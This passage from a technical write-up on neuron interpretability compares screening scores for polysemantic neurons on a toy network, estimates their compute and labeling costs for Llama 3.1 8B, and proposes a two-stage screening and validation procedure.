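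### The example network's scores together

None of these studies tested output entropy, the linearity score or the weight spectrum as a screen. The example network allows a small comparison. Scores "for A" use the presence of feature A as the label, and the last two rows are new.

| Score | Sign of a candidate | A | AND | OR | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of firing (bits) | Low | 1 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 1 |
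| Entropy of exact values (bits) | Low | 1 | 0.811 | 1.5 | 1 |
| LAPE for A (bits) | Low | 0 | 0 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Selectivity index for A | High | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mean difference for A | High | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Mutual information with A (bits) | High | 1 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0 |
| F1 for A | High | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Similarity of saliency maps | High | 1 | None | 0.47 | 1 |
| Linearity (R²) | High | 1 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1 |
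| Variability of the Jacobian | Low | 100% | 173% | 58% | 100% |
| Squared length of the weights | Unclear | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Ablation, if only OR feeds the output | High | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Correlation with the other neurons' average | Low | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with the best description | High | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 |

A good screen would rank the polysemantic OR neuron below the three clean detectors, but only three rows do. One is the entropy of exact values, which would also reject a neuron whose activation varies gradually with one feature. Another is co-activation, which works partly by luck, because the OR neuron's activation equals the sum of the other three neurons' activations on every input.

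The last row shows each neuron's highest correlation with any of the descriptions "A", "B", "both" and "either". The scores depend on having the right descriptions. With only "A" and "B", AND would score 0.58 and OR 0.69, which reverses their order.

Even the best formula gives the highest score to a questionable description of OR. "Both" has a correlation of 0.93 because it matches OR's strongest activation, although OR also fires on two inputs that have only one of the two features. "Either" predicts exactly when OR fires but has a correlation of only 0.66. When applied to firing, IoU is 1 for "either" and 0.33 for "both". Separate scores for activation strength and firing are therefore worth reporting. Neither score would show that the two halves of "Korean text or a web request" are unrelated, so somebody still has to read the description.

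### Costs for Llama 3.1 8B

The following estimates are for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each. A forward pass takes roughly one multiplication and one addition (a multiply-add) per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds per prompt. A backward pass that computes gradients only for activations takes about as many. Jacobians need only the layers below a neuron and ablations need only those above it, so each involves about half the layers on average.

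| Measurement | Labels needed | Passes through the model | Multiply-adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output entropy | None | 1,000 forward | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| LAPE | Language of each text | 1,000 forward | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Correlation or mutual information with a concept | Concept in each input | 1,000 forward | 8 × 10¹⁴, plus scoring |
| Linearity score | None | 1,000 forward | 1 × 10¹⁵, with regressions |
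| RelP | Output to explain | 1,000 forward, 1,000 backward | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Output to explain | 10,000 forward, 10,000 backward | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Spectra of the MLP weights | None | None | 2.3 × 10¹³, times a constant |
| Full input Jacobian | None | 459 million backward | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Ablation of each neuron | Output to measure | 459 million forward | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |

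Computing the full Jacobian takes a lot of compute because it needs one backward pass for each neuron on each input. Making a saliency map for every neuron needs just as many passes, while RelP needs only one per input.

Weight spectra take far less compute than Jacobians, although they had a reputation in 2023 for being computationally demanding. Decomposing one 14,336 × 4,096 matrix takes about 14,336 × 4,096², or 2.4 × 10¹¹, multiply-adds, times a constant that depends on the algorithm. Llama has three such matrices in each of its 32 MLP blocks. With a constant of 10, decomposing all 96 would take less compute than running the model on the 1,000 prompts, and about 1/800,000 of the compute needed for the full Jacobians.

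Labeling often costs more than computing. If a neuron fires on 0.1% of a 100,000-token sample, checking whether its activating tokens fit a description takes 100 labels, while computing F1 or correlation on the whole sample takes 100,000. Oikarinen and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons why human studies usually include only activating inputs. The human experiment on 767 image units cost at least $12,000, or about $16 per unit. At that price, testing every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would cost over $7 million.

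### A two-stage procedure

Given these differences in compute, researchers can score every neuron with a fast measurement and run the slower tests only on a short list. For the first stage, they can run the model once over a large, varied collection of text and record how often each neuron fires, its average activation and its standard deviation. If they have labels for a concept, the averages with and without it are enough to compute correlation. If they want to explain a particular behaviour, RelP scores each neuron's contribution to it. They should rank neurons within each layer, correct for the number of tests, and compare the results with those from shuffled labels and from a model with random weights.

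Suppose 1,000 neurons pass the screen. In the second stage, a person or a language model describes each neuron using examples from its whole range of activations, including inputs that don't activate it. They then test the description on text that wasn't used to screen the neurons or write the description.

Researchers can label fewer inputs if they add extra activating ones to the test set, provided that they correct for the imbalance afterwards. For example, suppose a neuron fires on 0.1% of tokens, and they check 100 tokens on which it fires and 100 on which it is silent. The description fits 90 of the activating tokens and 2 of the silent ones. In this sample, 98% of the tokens that fit also activate the neuron, and F1 is 0.94. But in a million tokens of ordinary text, the description would fit 900 activating tokens and 19,980 silent ones. Only 4% of the tokens that fit would activate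 the neuron, and F1 would be 0.08. This corrected estimate depends heavily on the two silent tokens that fit the description, so the researchers would need to check many more silent tokens to make it reliable.

The same test should cover two control groups, and the describer should not be able to tell which neurons are controls and which are candidates. The first group is random neurons from the same layers, which show whether the screen helped. At the 1.7% rate from the GPT-2 study, about 17 of 1,000 random neurons would have good descriptions. The second group is a sample of the neurons that the screen rejected, which gives an estimate of how many good ones it missed.

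Finally, the researchers ablate the neurons whose descriptions passed and measure the effect on text where the description applies and on text where it does not. They compare the results with ablations of random neurons that fire about as often. Ablating 1,000 neurons separately on 1,000 prompts would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ multiply-adds, roughly as many as running the model on 50 million tokens. They should also ablate the neurons in groups, because several neurons may do the same job.
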